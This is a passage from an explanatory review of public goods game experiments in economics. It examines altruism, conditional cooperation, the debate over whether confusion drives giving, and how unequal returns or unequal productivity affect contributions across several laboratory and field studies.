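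They also rejected altruism, but they tested a different kind from the one in the noisy-choice model. Their altruist cares about how much of the good the group gets, and so gives less when others give more. In a linear game, an altruist who puts a fixed weight on others' earnings does not react to others' contributions, because each token does the same amount of good however much others give. The reanalysis still shows that such altruism cannot be the only motive, since players clearly reacted to what others gave.

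Another of their estimates is harder to reconcile with fixed-weight altruism. Raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 increased the share of tokens that players wanted to give by about 40 percentage points in groups of four, but by only about 16 in groups of ten. A higher return benefits more people in a larger group, so a fixed-weight altruist should respond more strongly in groups of ten.

Goeree and colleagues tested for inequity aversion in their data and found no sign that people disliked earning less than others. If anything, their players preferred others to earn more. This is compatible with Ashley and colleagues' result if the dislike appears only once people discover that others have given less. In a mixed group, high-return members are more likely to discover this, since they usually give more than the average. But Ashley and colleagues' players all had the same return as their partners,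 so those who gave more earned less. When members value the good differently, a high-return member can give more than the others and still earn more.

### Cheaper giving and the gap between types

When two members have a return of 0.7 and two a return of 0.3 because they value the good differently, a token from a high-return member helps the others less than one from a low-return member. High-return members' larger contributions must therefore come from their lower cost of giving, but people could respond to that cost out of altruism, warm glow or carelessness.

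The estimates by Goeree and colleagues give a rough idea of how much altruism adds. The table below applies them to this group, in which each player has 25 tokens and a kept token is worth 5 cents, and then sets the altruism weight to zero with the noise unchanged.

| | High-return member gives | Low-return member gives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight of 0.10 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| No altruism | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

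In this calculation, altruism raises giving by both types, but nearly nine-tenths of the gap between them would remain without it. Most of the gap comes from noise, which here covers anything the model leaves out that makes people more willing to give when giving costs them less.

The individual estimates suggest a larger role for altruism. An altruist who never makes mistakes would give with a return of 0.7 but not with 0.3 if the weight they put on others' earnings was between about 0.23 and 0.41. Seven of the 32 players had weights in that range, and two had higher ones. Without noise, nine of the 32 would therefore give everything as high-return members and two as low-return members, which is also a substantial gap. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether unselfish choices can follow a consistent set of preferences, as ordinary purchases do. If they can,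 altruists also have reason to give more when giving costs them less, so a strong response to cost is not evidence of indifference to others.

Mistakes should fade as players learn, so comparing players with more and less experience helps to judge between the two explanations. Palfrey and Prisbrey's players did become more self-interested with experience. But in Isaac and Walker's uniform groups, experienced players still gave far more in the last period when the return was higher. In Fisher and colleagues' mixed groups, the gap between high-return and low-return members was clearer in the second ten periods than in the first. Beginners' mistakes are therefore unlikely to be the only reason high-return members give more.

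## Giving on condition that others give

In the games that Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed, players who had given more than the others gave less in the next round. But a repeated game shows only how players responded to what their group happened to do, not what they would have done in a more generous group. To find that out, economists use the strategy method, in which players state in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the others. It has been used mainly to identify conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more.

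### Paying for answers to hypothetical questions

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the strategy method with 44 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, each with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. They first answered ten questions about how the game worked, all of them correctly, and then played it once in these steps:

1. Each player chooses an unconditional contribution without knowing what the others will give.
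2. Each player fills in a contribution schedule. It has 21 rows, one for every average from 0 to 20 tokens that the other three might give, and the player enters a contribution in each row.
3. A die picks one member of each group. That member's schedule counts, and so do the unconditional contributions of the other three.
4. The experimenters work out the average of those three contributions, rounded to a whole number, and the fourth member gives the amount entered in that row.

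Suppose the other three members give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, and the fourth has entered 5 in the row for an average of 6. The group gives 23 tokens in total, so the fourth member earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2 tokens. Entering 0 would have earned 27.2. Any row could be the one that counts, so a generous answer in any row can cost the player money. A player who understands the game and cares only about money should therefore enter 0 in all 21 rows. But the expected cost of each generous answer is small, because the die picks a given player's schedule only one time in four, and the others' choices then select a single row.

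Players could not use their schedules to build a reputation, because they played only once. They also had little selfish reason to contribute unconditionally. A player who gives three extra tokens loses 1.8 tokens after their own return and raises the average by 1. If the fourth member matches the average exactly, that member gives one more token, which is worth only 0.4 to the first player.

### How many people give conditionally

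Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, and 13 entered 0 in every row. Six had hump-shaped schedules: they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, repeated the procedure with 140 students and the same return, and found similar shares.

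| | Players | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |

*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. The studies had not always sorted players by the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk reclassified the players under refined definitions. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, while very few people gave more than a minimal amount regardless of what others did. The mix of other types may vary between countries. An experiment by Herrmann and Thöni in Russia, listed in a catalogue of replications kept by the reproducible-research network FORRT, found about as many conditional cooperators as in Switzerland but different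 shares of the other types.

Players classed as "conditional cooperators" differ widely in how much they give. Under the usual rule, a player qualifies if their entries rise reliably with the others' average, even if they would give only 2 tokens when everyone else gives 20. In the 2001 experiment, only 11.9 percent of conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they were responding to. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) argues that people who consistently give less than others should not be called cooperators at all. In its online survey of 265 people in Hungary, 80.4 percent were conditional cooperators by the usual rule. Under its stricter rules, 42.6 percent matched the others exactly and 13.6 percent were "conditional free riders", who never gave more than the others' average.

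Exact matching was much rarer in Zurich, where about 9 percent of students did it in each experiment. The Hungarian researchers did not pay people according to their answers, so matching cost them no money, which may explain part of the difference. The share also depends on the definition of matching. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) count people who match others exactly or almost exactly, and report a share of 38.8 percent.

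A schedule based on averages also leaves out how evenly the others give. *Human cooperation in groups* (van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with a return of 0.5, in which 240 people in the Netherlands said what they would give if each of three others gave 0, 10 or 20 tokens. The researchers set aside 22 people whose answers never changed. Of the rest, 95 percent gave nothing if the others all gave nothing, and 72 percent gave everything if the others all did. When the average stayed the same but the others gave less evenly, 39.9 percent tended to give less and 25.2 percent tended to give more. A group in which two members give a lot and one gives nothing may therefore lose more support than a group with the same average but more even giving.

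*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* cites a survey by John Ledyard, which found that players typically give 40 to 60 percent of their tokens when everyone has the same return. Unconditional contributions in the 2001 experiment were lower, averaging 6.7 tokens out of 20 overall, 8.4 among conditional cooperators and 2.0 among free riders. In Fischbacher and Gächter's repeated game, players gave about 8 tokens at first and only about 2 by the tenth round, so the 40 to 60 percent range describes the start of a game better than its end.

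### How small shortfalls add up

Conditional cooperation can explain this decay even if nobody sets out to free-ride. Suppose every member of a group gives 10 tokens in the first round and then, in each later round, gives 80 percent of the previous round's average. Each member's contribution falls to 8 tokens in the second round, 6.4 in the third, and about 3.3 by the sixth.

The table shows the average contribution per member in this group, in a group where everyone matches the others exactly, and in a group where three members match exactly but the fourth never gives.

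| Further rounds | Everyone matches exactly | Everyone gives 80% of the average | Three match exactly, one gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |

In the last column, each matching member sees two others giving and one giving nothing, so each gives a third less than before. One free rider among exact matchers brings contributions down faster than a 20 percent shortfall by everyone. Real groups usually contain both free riders and people who give less than they see others give. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore expected stable positive contributions to be very unlikely, and the speed of the decline to depend on who was in the group.

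All the players in these experiments have equal returns, so the results are evidence that people in general give less when others give little, but not that high-return members do. With a return of 0.7, giving a token costs the giver 0.3, compared with 0.6 in the Zurich experiments, and people might match others more closely when giving costs less. High-return members might also expect less from partners who gain less, or resent them more. Only schedules from players with unequal returns can show which of these happens.

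### Falling expectations or imperfect matching

In most games, players do not know what the others are about to give, so they act on what they expect. Contributions could therefore fall because people become more pessimistic, even if all of them are willing to match the others in full. Fischbacher and Gächter designed their experiment to separate this explanation from imperfect matching. Their 140 students filled in a schedule and also played ten rounds in groups that changed at random after every round. In each round, they guessed the other three's average contribution and earned a small bonus if they were close. Three of the six sessions started with the schedules, and the other three started with the ten rounds.

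Expectations moved only part of the way towards what the others had just given:

new expectation = 0.12 + 0.415 × others' last average + 0.569 × old expectation

A player who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. If the others gave what the player expected, the expectation would hardly change. Taken literally, the estimates imply that pessimism alone could lower giving by at most 14 percent over the remaining nine rounds. A straight line fitted to actual giving falls by about three-quarters, from 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth.

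Fischbacher and Gächter then ran simulations in which they changed how players gave and how they formed expectations.

| How simulated players give | What they expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They match their expectation exactly | As estimated from the experiment | Giving stays near 8 tokens |
| They follow their own schedules | The others' last average | Giving falls faster than in the experiment |
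| They combine their schedules with their expectations, as estimated | As estimated from the experiment | Giving falls much as in the experiment |
| They all follow the average schedule | As estimated from the experiment | Similar, but giving levels off towards the end |

These results suggest that imperfect matching causes the decay. Players' expectations adjust slowly, which delays the decay because they keep expecting others to give more than they recently have.

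Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that giving would decline even without free riders, who only speed up the decline. The simulation with identical players does not prove this, because the average schedule includes the free riders' zeros. On average, players gave 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for every token in the others' average contribution. Conditional cooperators were 55 percent of the sample, so even if the whole 0.425 came from them, they would add on average only about 0.77 tokens for each extra token from others. This supports the conclusion and is close to the 80 percent in the example above.

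Some of the third simulation's numbers came from the same ten rounds that it reproduces, so its close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The finding that schedules helped to predict what individuals gave is more informative. Fischbacher and Gächter left out the 10 percent of students whose schedules fitted no type, and found that the rest gave roughly a weighted average of what their schedules implied and what they expected from others. A student who expected 8 tokens from others, and whose schedule implied giving 5 in that case, would give about 6.3.

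The weight on the schedule rose from 0.39 in the first five rounds to 0.61 in the last five. Students therefore gave more at first than their schedules implied and later kept closer to them. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some players may have been trying to raise the others' expectations, even though the groups kept changing. But players who were gradually learning that giving cost them money could have produced the same pattern.

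### Whether schedules stay the same

This explanation assumes that players keep roughly the same schedules while their contributions fall. After the 2001 experiment, the students filled in a second schedule for no money and gave almost identical answers, but they had played no further rounds in between. The 2009 experiment allows a better test because students in half of the sessions filled in their schedules after playing ten rounds. These schedules were no less generous on average than those filled in beforehand, and 18 students entered only zeros, compared with 14 in the other sessions. However, the two sets of schedules came from different people, so comparing them would not reveal individual changes that cancelled out.

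Later studies disagree about whether players' types are stable over time. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* cites Volk and colleagues (2012) and Gächter and colleagues (2022) as evidence that they are, and Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) as an exception. If players' schedules become less generous with experience, decay has a second cause, and a group could stop cooperating even if its members started out matching each other's contributions exactly.

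People may also change their schedules when the payoffs change. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2024, published in *Economic Theory* in 2026), Baader, Gächter and colleagues had people play 64 social dilemma games and estimated how much weight each person put on others' earnings and how noisy their choices were. Most people put a positive weight on others' earnings. Baader and colleagues concluded that conditional cooperation results from these preferences combined with a game's incentives, and is not a fixed trait. A player classed as a conditional cooperator at a return of 0.4 may therefore behave differently at 0.7.

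### Conditional giving to computers

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleagues dispute that schedules show any concern for others. In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people fill in the same kind of schedule with computers as the other players, so nobody else gained from what they gave. About half still qualified as conditional cooperators. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that Ferraro and Vossler had found much the same in 2010.

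Burton-Chellew and his colleagues infer that many players misunderstand the game. These players might think, for example, that giving earns them more when others give too. As they play, they notice that giving lowers their earnings, so they give less. In this account, giving declines because selfish people learn how to make money, and disappointment with others plays little part.

The computer test removes the benefit to other people and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. If people give as much to computers as to humans, the experimenter cannot take a rising schedule as proof of concern for others. But the test cannot show why people give to computers. Some may be confused, and others may be following a habit of matching that they learned from dealing with other people. A form with 21 rows may also suggest to players that their answers should change from row to row.

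*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) tests the learning account more directly. The experimenters varied whether players could learn from their own earnings and whether they could respond to the others' contributions. Giving fell most when players knew their earnings, whether or not they also knew what the others gave. Most players showed signs of confusion when they played with computers or answered direct questions about the game, and more than half said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

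Players who know the formula can work out the others' total from their own earnings, and their own earnings from the others' total. If everyone did this, contributions should fall equally fast with either kind of information. The steeper fall when players were told their earnings therefore suggests that many did not make the calculation. It does not show that learning is the only cause of decay, because a conditional cooperator can also tell from low earnings that the others have given little.

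Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared how fast giving fell in 237 published experiments and again concluded that learning explains the decline better than altruism does. The comparison covers far more data than any single experiment, but the experiments also differed in many ways that were not of interest, and those differences may have affected the result.

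Other evidence suggests that learning is not the whole explanation. In 1988, James Andreoni found that giving recovered when he restarted a game, which should not happen if players had simply learned to free-ride. Defenders of the learning account attribute such recoveries to self-interest combined with false beliefs about the payoffs. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compares the standard game with a version in which players have limited information. It reports that simple learning could not produce the kind of decline that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and that confusion does not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are.

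### Does better training remove the effect?

If confusion produces conditional cooperation, players who understand the game should show much less of it. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave players extra training in two experiments, then compared play with humans to play with computers. Players gave significantly more when they played with humans, and the mix of player types also differed. They concluded that concern for others plays a crucial part in giving to humans, and suggested that social norms may be the main reason for giving to computers.

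Two letters in response questioned whether the training had worked. Players had to answer a quiz correctly before they could continue, and by Wang and colleagues' measure only 2.5 percent misunderstood the game in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second. But in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 percent of players in the second experiment still got the 2016 study's comprehension question wrong. They add that contributions showed a rising pattern even when players faced computers. The gap between 4 and 74 percent shows how much the estimate of confusion depends on the question. Players can learn to calculate earnings in a quiz without realising that giving nothing earns them the most whatever the others do.

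Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer control questions and less feedback. Without one, the experiments cannot show whether better training reduced confusion, or how players would have behaved with less training. Other experimenters have varied this kind of information directly, by telling only some players which choices earn the most for themselves and for the group. The information made no statistically significant difference to schedules, or to contributions and expectations in a repeated game.

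The extra giving to humans is the best evidence in this exchange that people care about more than their own earnings, because it appeared when real people stood to benefit. Giving to computers could come from confusion or from a norm of matching, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The higher average towards humans also doesn't show that people stop giving because others give too little, since a person with a fixed concern for others would also give more to humans than to computers.

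The dispute affects how one should expect high-return members to respond when others start to give. If they withdraw because others give too little, evidence that the others have started to give should bring some of them back. That evidence would have little effect if they withdraw because they have learned that giving costs them money. High-return members might take longer to learn this than low-return members, however, since each token they give costs them less.

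## How cooperators respond to unequal returns and unequal capability

*Heterogeneous reactions to heterogeneity in returns from public goods* (Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier, 2013) tested whether conditional cooperators behave differently in mixed groups by collecting contribution schedules from the same people under equal and unequal returns.

### The same people with equal and unequal returns

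The 228 participants, most of them students at the University of Konstanz, played in groups of four and each had 20 tokens per game. In one version, every member had a return of 0.4. In another, the good was worth more to two members, who had a return of 0.5, than to the other two, who had a return of 0.3. The returns add up to 1.6 in both versions, so each token contributed was worth the same to the group as a whole.

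Players first chose an unconditional contribution for each version and later filled in a schedule for each. In the unequal version, they stated what they would give with the high return and with the low one, and a die roll later determined which answer could count. In a third version, they knew that two members would have the high return and two the low one, but chose without knowing their own. They saw no results until the end, and the experimenters paid them for one game picked at random.

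The table shows average contributions in tokens. The schedule figures are averages over all 21 rows.

| | Unconditional | Schedule, all players | Schedule, conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns of 0.4 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| High return of 0.5 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Low return of 0.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Average of high and low | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Own return unknown | 6.3 | 5.5 | 7.2 |

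Unequal returns reduced unconditional giving by about a fifth on average. People gave 44 percent less with the low return than with equal returns, but hardly any more with the high return. But in the schedules, average giving across the low and high returns was almost the same as with equal returns, and the difference was not significant.

The schedules are a cleaner test of whether unequal returns make people less willing to cooperate, because unconditional contributions also depend on what people expect others to give. If someone enters less in the row for an average of 8 tokens when returns are unequal, lower expectations can't explain the drop, because that row fixes what the others give. Each person also filled in every schedule, so the drop can't come from a chance difference between two sets of people. Fisher and colleagues' 1995 experiment could not rule out either explanation.

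Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that unequal returns reduce giving mainly by making people more pessimistic about what others will give. They suggested that players may not know which rule others are following, such as equal contributions or equal earnings.

### Do high-return members match more closely?

About 63 percent of the players were conditional cooperators, and the contributions in their schedules were significantly lower under unequal returns, by 9 percent on average. The overall average partly hides this fall because players with hump-shaped schedules made more generous entries. Some of the fall may come from how the experimenters classified players. They used the equal-return schedule both for the classification and as the baseline, so anyone who happened to fill it in generously was likely to look less generous afterwards.

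The paper's regression estimates show where the reaction occurred. The table gives the number of tokens that a typical conditional cooperator contributes.

| Others' average | Equal returns of 0.4 | High return of 0.5 | Low return of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 10.6 |

The high return made conditional cooperators give slightly more when others gave little, but not when others gave a lot. The low return made them match others' contributions less closely, and they fell further short as others gave more. In a mixed group, high-return members would therefore cooperate about as readily as people with equal returns, but their low-return partners would match them somewhat less.

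High-return members may still have been discouraged by having low-return partners. Their own return was 0.5, up from 0.4 in the equal version, which alone should have made them more generous. The experiment had no uniform groups with a return of 0.5, so it cannot show whether inequality cancelled out part of that increase. But it held the total return constant, which makes it better than Fisher and colleagues' experiment for judging the effect of inequality on the whole group.

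The evidence for pessimism is also indirect, because the experimenters did not ask players what they expected. Players gave 3.9 tokens more with the high return than with the low one when they chose unconditionally, but only 1.2 tokens more in the schedules. Expectations do not easily explain why the difference was larger in the unconditional choices. A low-return member has two high-return partners and a high-return member has only one, so the low-return member has reason to expect more from the others.

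A form listing the others' contributions may draw attention to matching and away from one's own return. If so, the schedules understate the effect of unequal returns on people without such a form. The schedules also did not show how much each type of member had given, and Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that some people may have matched the average simply because they lacked the information to apply a more demanding idea of fairness.

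### Whom people compare themselves with

Averages conceal large differences between conditional cooperators. To explain these, Fischbacher and colleagues used a model of inequity aversion by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For a member of a group of four, it is:

utility = own earnings − (α/3) × total shortfall behind richer members − (β/3) × total lead over poorer members

Here α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Suppose everyone has a return of 0.4 and one player is ahead of the other three because those three have given more. Giving one token costs the player 0.6 and reduces their lead over each of the others by 1, which is worth β to them in total. The player therefore matches the others if β is above 0.6 and gives nothing if it is below.

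With returns of 0.5 and 0.3, earnings are equal only if high-return members give 7/3 times as much as low-return members. For example, if high-return members give 14 tokens each and low-return members give 6 each, everyone earns 26.

The original model assumes that people compare themselves with everyone in the group. Fischbacher and colleagues also considered people who compare themselves only with the member who has the same return, or only with the two members who have the other return. The table shows what a player with a strong dislike of being ahead would give if the others gave 9 tokens on average.

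| Compares own earnings with | High-return member gives | Low-return member gives |
|---|---|---|
| The member with the same return | 9 | 9 |
| All three other members | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| The two members with the other return | 18 | 3 |

The researchers then used a statistical procedure to group the 144 conditional cooperators by how their schedules changed. The changes below are in tokens, relative to the schedule with equal returns.

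| Share of conditional cooperators | Change with high return | Change with low return | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9% | 0.0 | +0.1 | They compare themselves with the member who has the same return |
| 17.4% | +0.6 | −1.6 | They compare themselves with everyone, or with the members who have the other return |
| 12.5% | +0.8 | −5.4 | They compare themselves with high-return members |
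| 14.6% | +1.8 | +0.8 | They compare themselves with low-return members |
| 16.7% | −4.7 | −5.0 | They dislike unequal returns in general |
| 6.9% | +5.3 | +3.4 | They give more whenever returns are unequal |

The largest group, nearly a third, did not react to inequality. The most worrying group for cooperation is the one-sixth of conditional cooperators who gave almost 5 tokens less whether their own return was high or low. They can't have given less because they expected others to do so, since the schedule held the others' giving fixed.

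The explanations in the last column are guesses based on the pattern of changes, since nobody asked the players whom they compared themselves with. The 17.4 percent who changed their contributions in both expected directions also changed them much less than the model predicts. Averaged over all rows, a strongly inequity-averse player who compares with everyone would give between 3 and 4 tokens more with the high return and almost 5 fewer with the low one. The players in this group gave 0.6 more and 1.6 fewer. Players filled in the equal-return schedule only once, so the experimenters could not measure how much answers varied by chance, and some of the smaller changes could be due to that variation.

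### When players do not know their own return

In the third version of the Konstanz game, each player had an even chance of a return of 0.3 or 0.5. Players gave 6.3 tokens unconditionally, compared with 8.4 in the equal version. Their expected return was still 0.4 and the total return to the group was unchanged, so the prospect of unequal returns itself seems to have lowered giving.

Not knowing one's own return added little to this effect. Players who did not know their return gave about 0.3 tokens less unconditionally than the average for players who did, and their schedules were lower by a similar amount. Conditional cooperators' entries averaged 7.2 tokens when the others averaged 10. The Fehr–Schmidt model had predicted at most 35 percent of the others' average, because a player who might turn out to have the low return risks giving too much.

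This result affects how earlier experiments should be read. Fischbacher and colleagues cite Dickinson (1998), Levati, Morone and Fiore (2009), and Gangadharan and Nemes (2009), who found that people gave less when the return was uncertain than when it was certain and equal. In Gangadharan and Nemes's experiment, giving fell whether or not players knew the probabilities. But uncertain returns may also turn out to be unequal, and the earlier designs did not separate the effect of uncertainty from that of inequality, which accounted for most of the fall in giving in Konstanz.

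The Konstanz players were uncertain about a die roll, but they all knew the odds, so they had no grounds for disagreeing about how valuable the good was. People outside the laboratory often disagree about this. Someone who doubts that a good is worth much differs from someone who is known to gain little from it, because new evidence might change the doubter's mind, and others might think the doubter is mistaken or making excuses. Results about people who gain unequally do not show how a group would handle such a disagreement.

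### Valuing the good more and producing more of it

*Heterogeneity and Cooperation* (Kölle, 2012), a doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, compared a member who values the good more with a member who produces more of it. In the experiment, 138 students played in groups of three that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each member had 20 tokens per round and saw what every other member gave and earned.

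In the 15 uniform groups, every member received 0.5 from each token anyone gave. In 16 other groups, one member valued the good three times as much as the others and received 1.5 from each token anyone gave. In another 15 groups, one member was three times as capable, so each of this member's tokens paid everyone 1.5, while an ordinary member's token paid everyone 0.5. In both kinds of mixed group, the special member got back 1.5 from each of their own tokens and so earned the most by giving everything. A player who cared only about money would behave the same way in both.

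In the first ten rounds, players could only contribute. In the last ten, they could also pay 1 token after each round to take 3 from another member. The table shows average contributions per round.

| | Uniform groups | One member values the good more | One member is more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special member, no punishment | – | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary members, no punishment | 9.5 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
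| Whole group, no punishment | 9.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Special member, with punishment | – | 18.0 | 19.8 |
| Ordinary members, with punishment | 16.5 | 10.3 | 18.4 |
| Whole group, with punishment | 16.5 | 12.8 | 18.9 |

When punishment was impossible, the special members gave about the same amount in both kinds of mixed group, but the ordinary members gave twice as much alongside a more capable member as alongside one who valued the good more. Giving in the groups with a more capable member also held up until close to the tenth round, while it declined steadily in the other two kinds of group.

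In the thesis's figures for the rounds without punishment, a member who valued the good more gave about 6.4 tokens more than a member of a uniform group, while the two ordinary members each gave about 3.2 tokens less, so the group's total was almost unchanged. *Heterogeneity and Cooperation* (2014), the journal version of the experiment, describes unequal valuations as harmful to cooperation compared with uniform groups, but in these figures only the ordinary members gave less.

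However, the unequal groups had stronger incentives to give than the uniform groups. Raising one member's return to 1.5 increased the group's total return per token from 1.5 to 2.5 and gave that member a selfish reason to give, yet total giving did not rise.

With punishment, groups in which one member valued the good more gave clearly less than the uniform groups. The ten rounds with punishment always followed the ten without it, so practice or the fresh start may have affected how much giving rose from one set to the next. But all three kinds of group played in this order, so the order would not by itself explain the differences between them.

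### How a contribution affects the others' earnings

Kölle attributes the contrast to how a contribution affects the other members' earnings. The table shows earnings in one round if the special member gives all 20 tokens and the others give nothing, and if everyone gives all 20.

| Who gives everything | Values the good more: special member / each ordinary member | More capable: special member / each ordinary member |
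|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| The special member | 30 / 30 | 30 / 50 |
| Everyone | 90 / 30 | 50 / 50 |

If the special member already gives everything, the ordinary members earn the same whether or not they both join in. They each earn 30 tokens alongside a member who values the good more, and 50 alongside a more capable one. But with the member who values the good more, joining in turns equal earnings into a gap of 60 tokens in that member's favour. With the more capable member, it removes a gap of 20 tokens in the ordinary members' favour. Someone who dislikes unequal earnings therefore has a reason to hold back in the first case and to contribute in the second.

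Ordinary members also responded differently to the special member's contributions depending on whether that member was more capable or valued the good more. In Kölle's regressions, each extra token from a capable member in one round went with 0.24 more tokens from an ordinary member in the next. For a member who valued the good more, the figure was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In both kinds of group, ordinary members responded much more strongly to each other than to the special member. Conditional cooperation therefore seems to depend on who gives as well as how much others give in total.

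Self-interest may have helped too. In a group with a capable member, an ordinary member who gives one more token loses 0.5. The regressions suggest that in the next round the capable member then gives 0.24 tokens more and the other ordinary member 0.51 more, which together are worth 0.61 to the original giver. In a group where one member values the good more, the same calculation gives only 0.40. These estimates come from correlations within groups and may overstate how much one person's giving changes another's. Even so, apart from any concern for fairness, ordinary members had more reason to keep a capable partner contributing than a partner who valued the good more.

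All the special members in this experiment had a return above 1, so their contributions could have looked selfish. In the Konstanz experiment every return was below 1, and conditional cooperators with the low return still matched others' contributions less closely than when returns were equal. This drop in matching was much smaller than the one among ordinary members in Cologne, but the returns were also much less unequal.

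### Who can see which members are more capable

In most of these games, a more capable member also gets more back from each token they give, so they lose less by giving. Fellner, Iida and colleagues (2011) removed this advantage in *Heterogeneous Productivity in Voluntary Public Good Provision*. They put 162 students in Jena into groups of six, in which three members' tokens were multiplied by 3.99 and the other three members' tokens by 1.33. Each token's product was divided equally among four other members, so every giver lost the full token. Members also valued the good equally, so they differed only in capability.

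Each group played 15 rounds with 17 tokens per member and saw a list of individual contributions after each round. The experimenters varied what else players knew. Some knew only their own multiplier, others knew that the group contained three members of each type, and still others could also see which type of member had made each contribution.

| What players knew | More capable members gave | Less capable members gave | Everyone gave |
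|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own multiplier | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| That there were three members of each type | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| Also which type made each contribution | 62% | 50% | 56% |

In the Jena experiment, more capable members gave more than the others only when players could link contributions to types. Members who knew only their own multiplier gave the same amount whichever type they were, even though a capable member's token helped others three times as much at the same cost. This casts doubt on the idea that people simply give more when their gifts do more good. Players in Goeree and colleagues' experiment did give more when others benefited more, but they had a handout that showed different benefits side by side. The Jena players who knew only their own multiplier had nothing to compare it with, which may be why it made no difference.

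Fellner and colleagues interpreted the second row of the table as a sign that players were trying to equalise the effects of their contributions. That would require less capable members to give three times as many tokens as the others, but they gave only about 1.2 times as many. Players with that aim should also have kept to the same pattern when types became visible, but the pattern reversed. The researchers leave open whether social pressure affects the two types differently. Capable members might feel more exposed when others can see that a capable member is contributing little, even though nobody can tell which one.

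The significance tests overstate the certainty of these differences. They treat 2,430 contributions as largely independent, but there were only nine groups for each level of information, and members of a group influenced one another for 15 rounds. A few unusually cooperative groups could have produced some of the differences.

Fellner and colleagues also offer an explanation for the puzzling first sequence in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, in which reminding players that returns might differ seemed to stop high-return members from holding back. They point out that information changed behaviour in a similar way in Jena. The parallel is loose, because they describe the high-return members in Fisher's experiment as giving less than the low-return members, whereas Fisher and colleagues compared them with high-return members of uniform groups.

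### Do mixed groups give less overall?

In a field experiment with 404 people from farming communities in Sri Lanka, people gave more in groups whose members received different returns from the public good than in groups with uniform returns. This is the opposite of the result for unconditional contributions in Konstanz. Barr, Owens and Perera (2017), in *Collective action when public good returns are heterogeneous*, described the public good as an electric fence that protects a village's crops from elephants. In groups of 12 to 16, each person decided once whether to keep 400 rupees or contribute it. In the uniform groups, each contribution paid every member the same amount, either 40, 60 or 80 rupees. In the mixed groups, each contribution paid half the members 40 rupees and the other half 80.

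In the mixed groups, 49.5 percent of people contributed, compared with 38.2 percent in the uniform groups. This difference was significant without controls. It shrank to about 6 percentage points with controls for personal characteristics and differences between communities. With further controls for household and farm characteristics, it fell to about 3 points and was no longer significant. There were only seven mixed sessions, so a few cooperative villages could have had a large effect on the result.

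A person's own return made no difference in this game, perhaps because all the returns were low. Contributing 400 rupees cost a person with the high return a net 320 rupees and a person with the low return 360, a smaller difference than in most laboratory games.

Barr and colleagues also asked the same people how many hours they would work on building a real fence if a charity supplied the materials. For each additional incident of crop damage they had suffered a month, people offered about 1.3 more hours. People in villages where damage was less evenly spread did not offer fewer hours. They gave up nothing by answering, but the fence mattered to them, and their gains from it differed because of their circumstances, not just an experimenter's payment scheme.

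The next table compares the experiments without punishment that had both mixed and uniform groups, or mixed and uniform versions of the game.

| Experiment | What members differed in | Total return in mixed groups | Earnings if everyone gives everything | Giving in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Cost of giving | Midway between the uniform groups | Equal | No significant difference |
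| Fischbacher and colleagues | Value of the good | Same | Unequal | 21% lower; almost unchanged in schedules |
| Kölle, first treatment | Value of the good | Higher | Unequal | No difference |
| Kölle, second treatment | Capability | Higher | Equal | 45% higher |
| Barr and colleagues | Value of the good | About the same on average | Unequal | 11 percentage points higher, but not robust |

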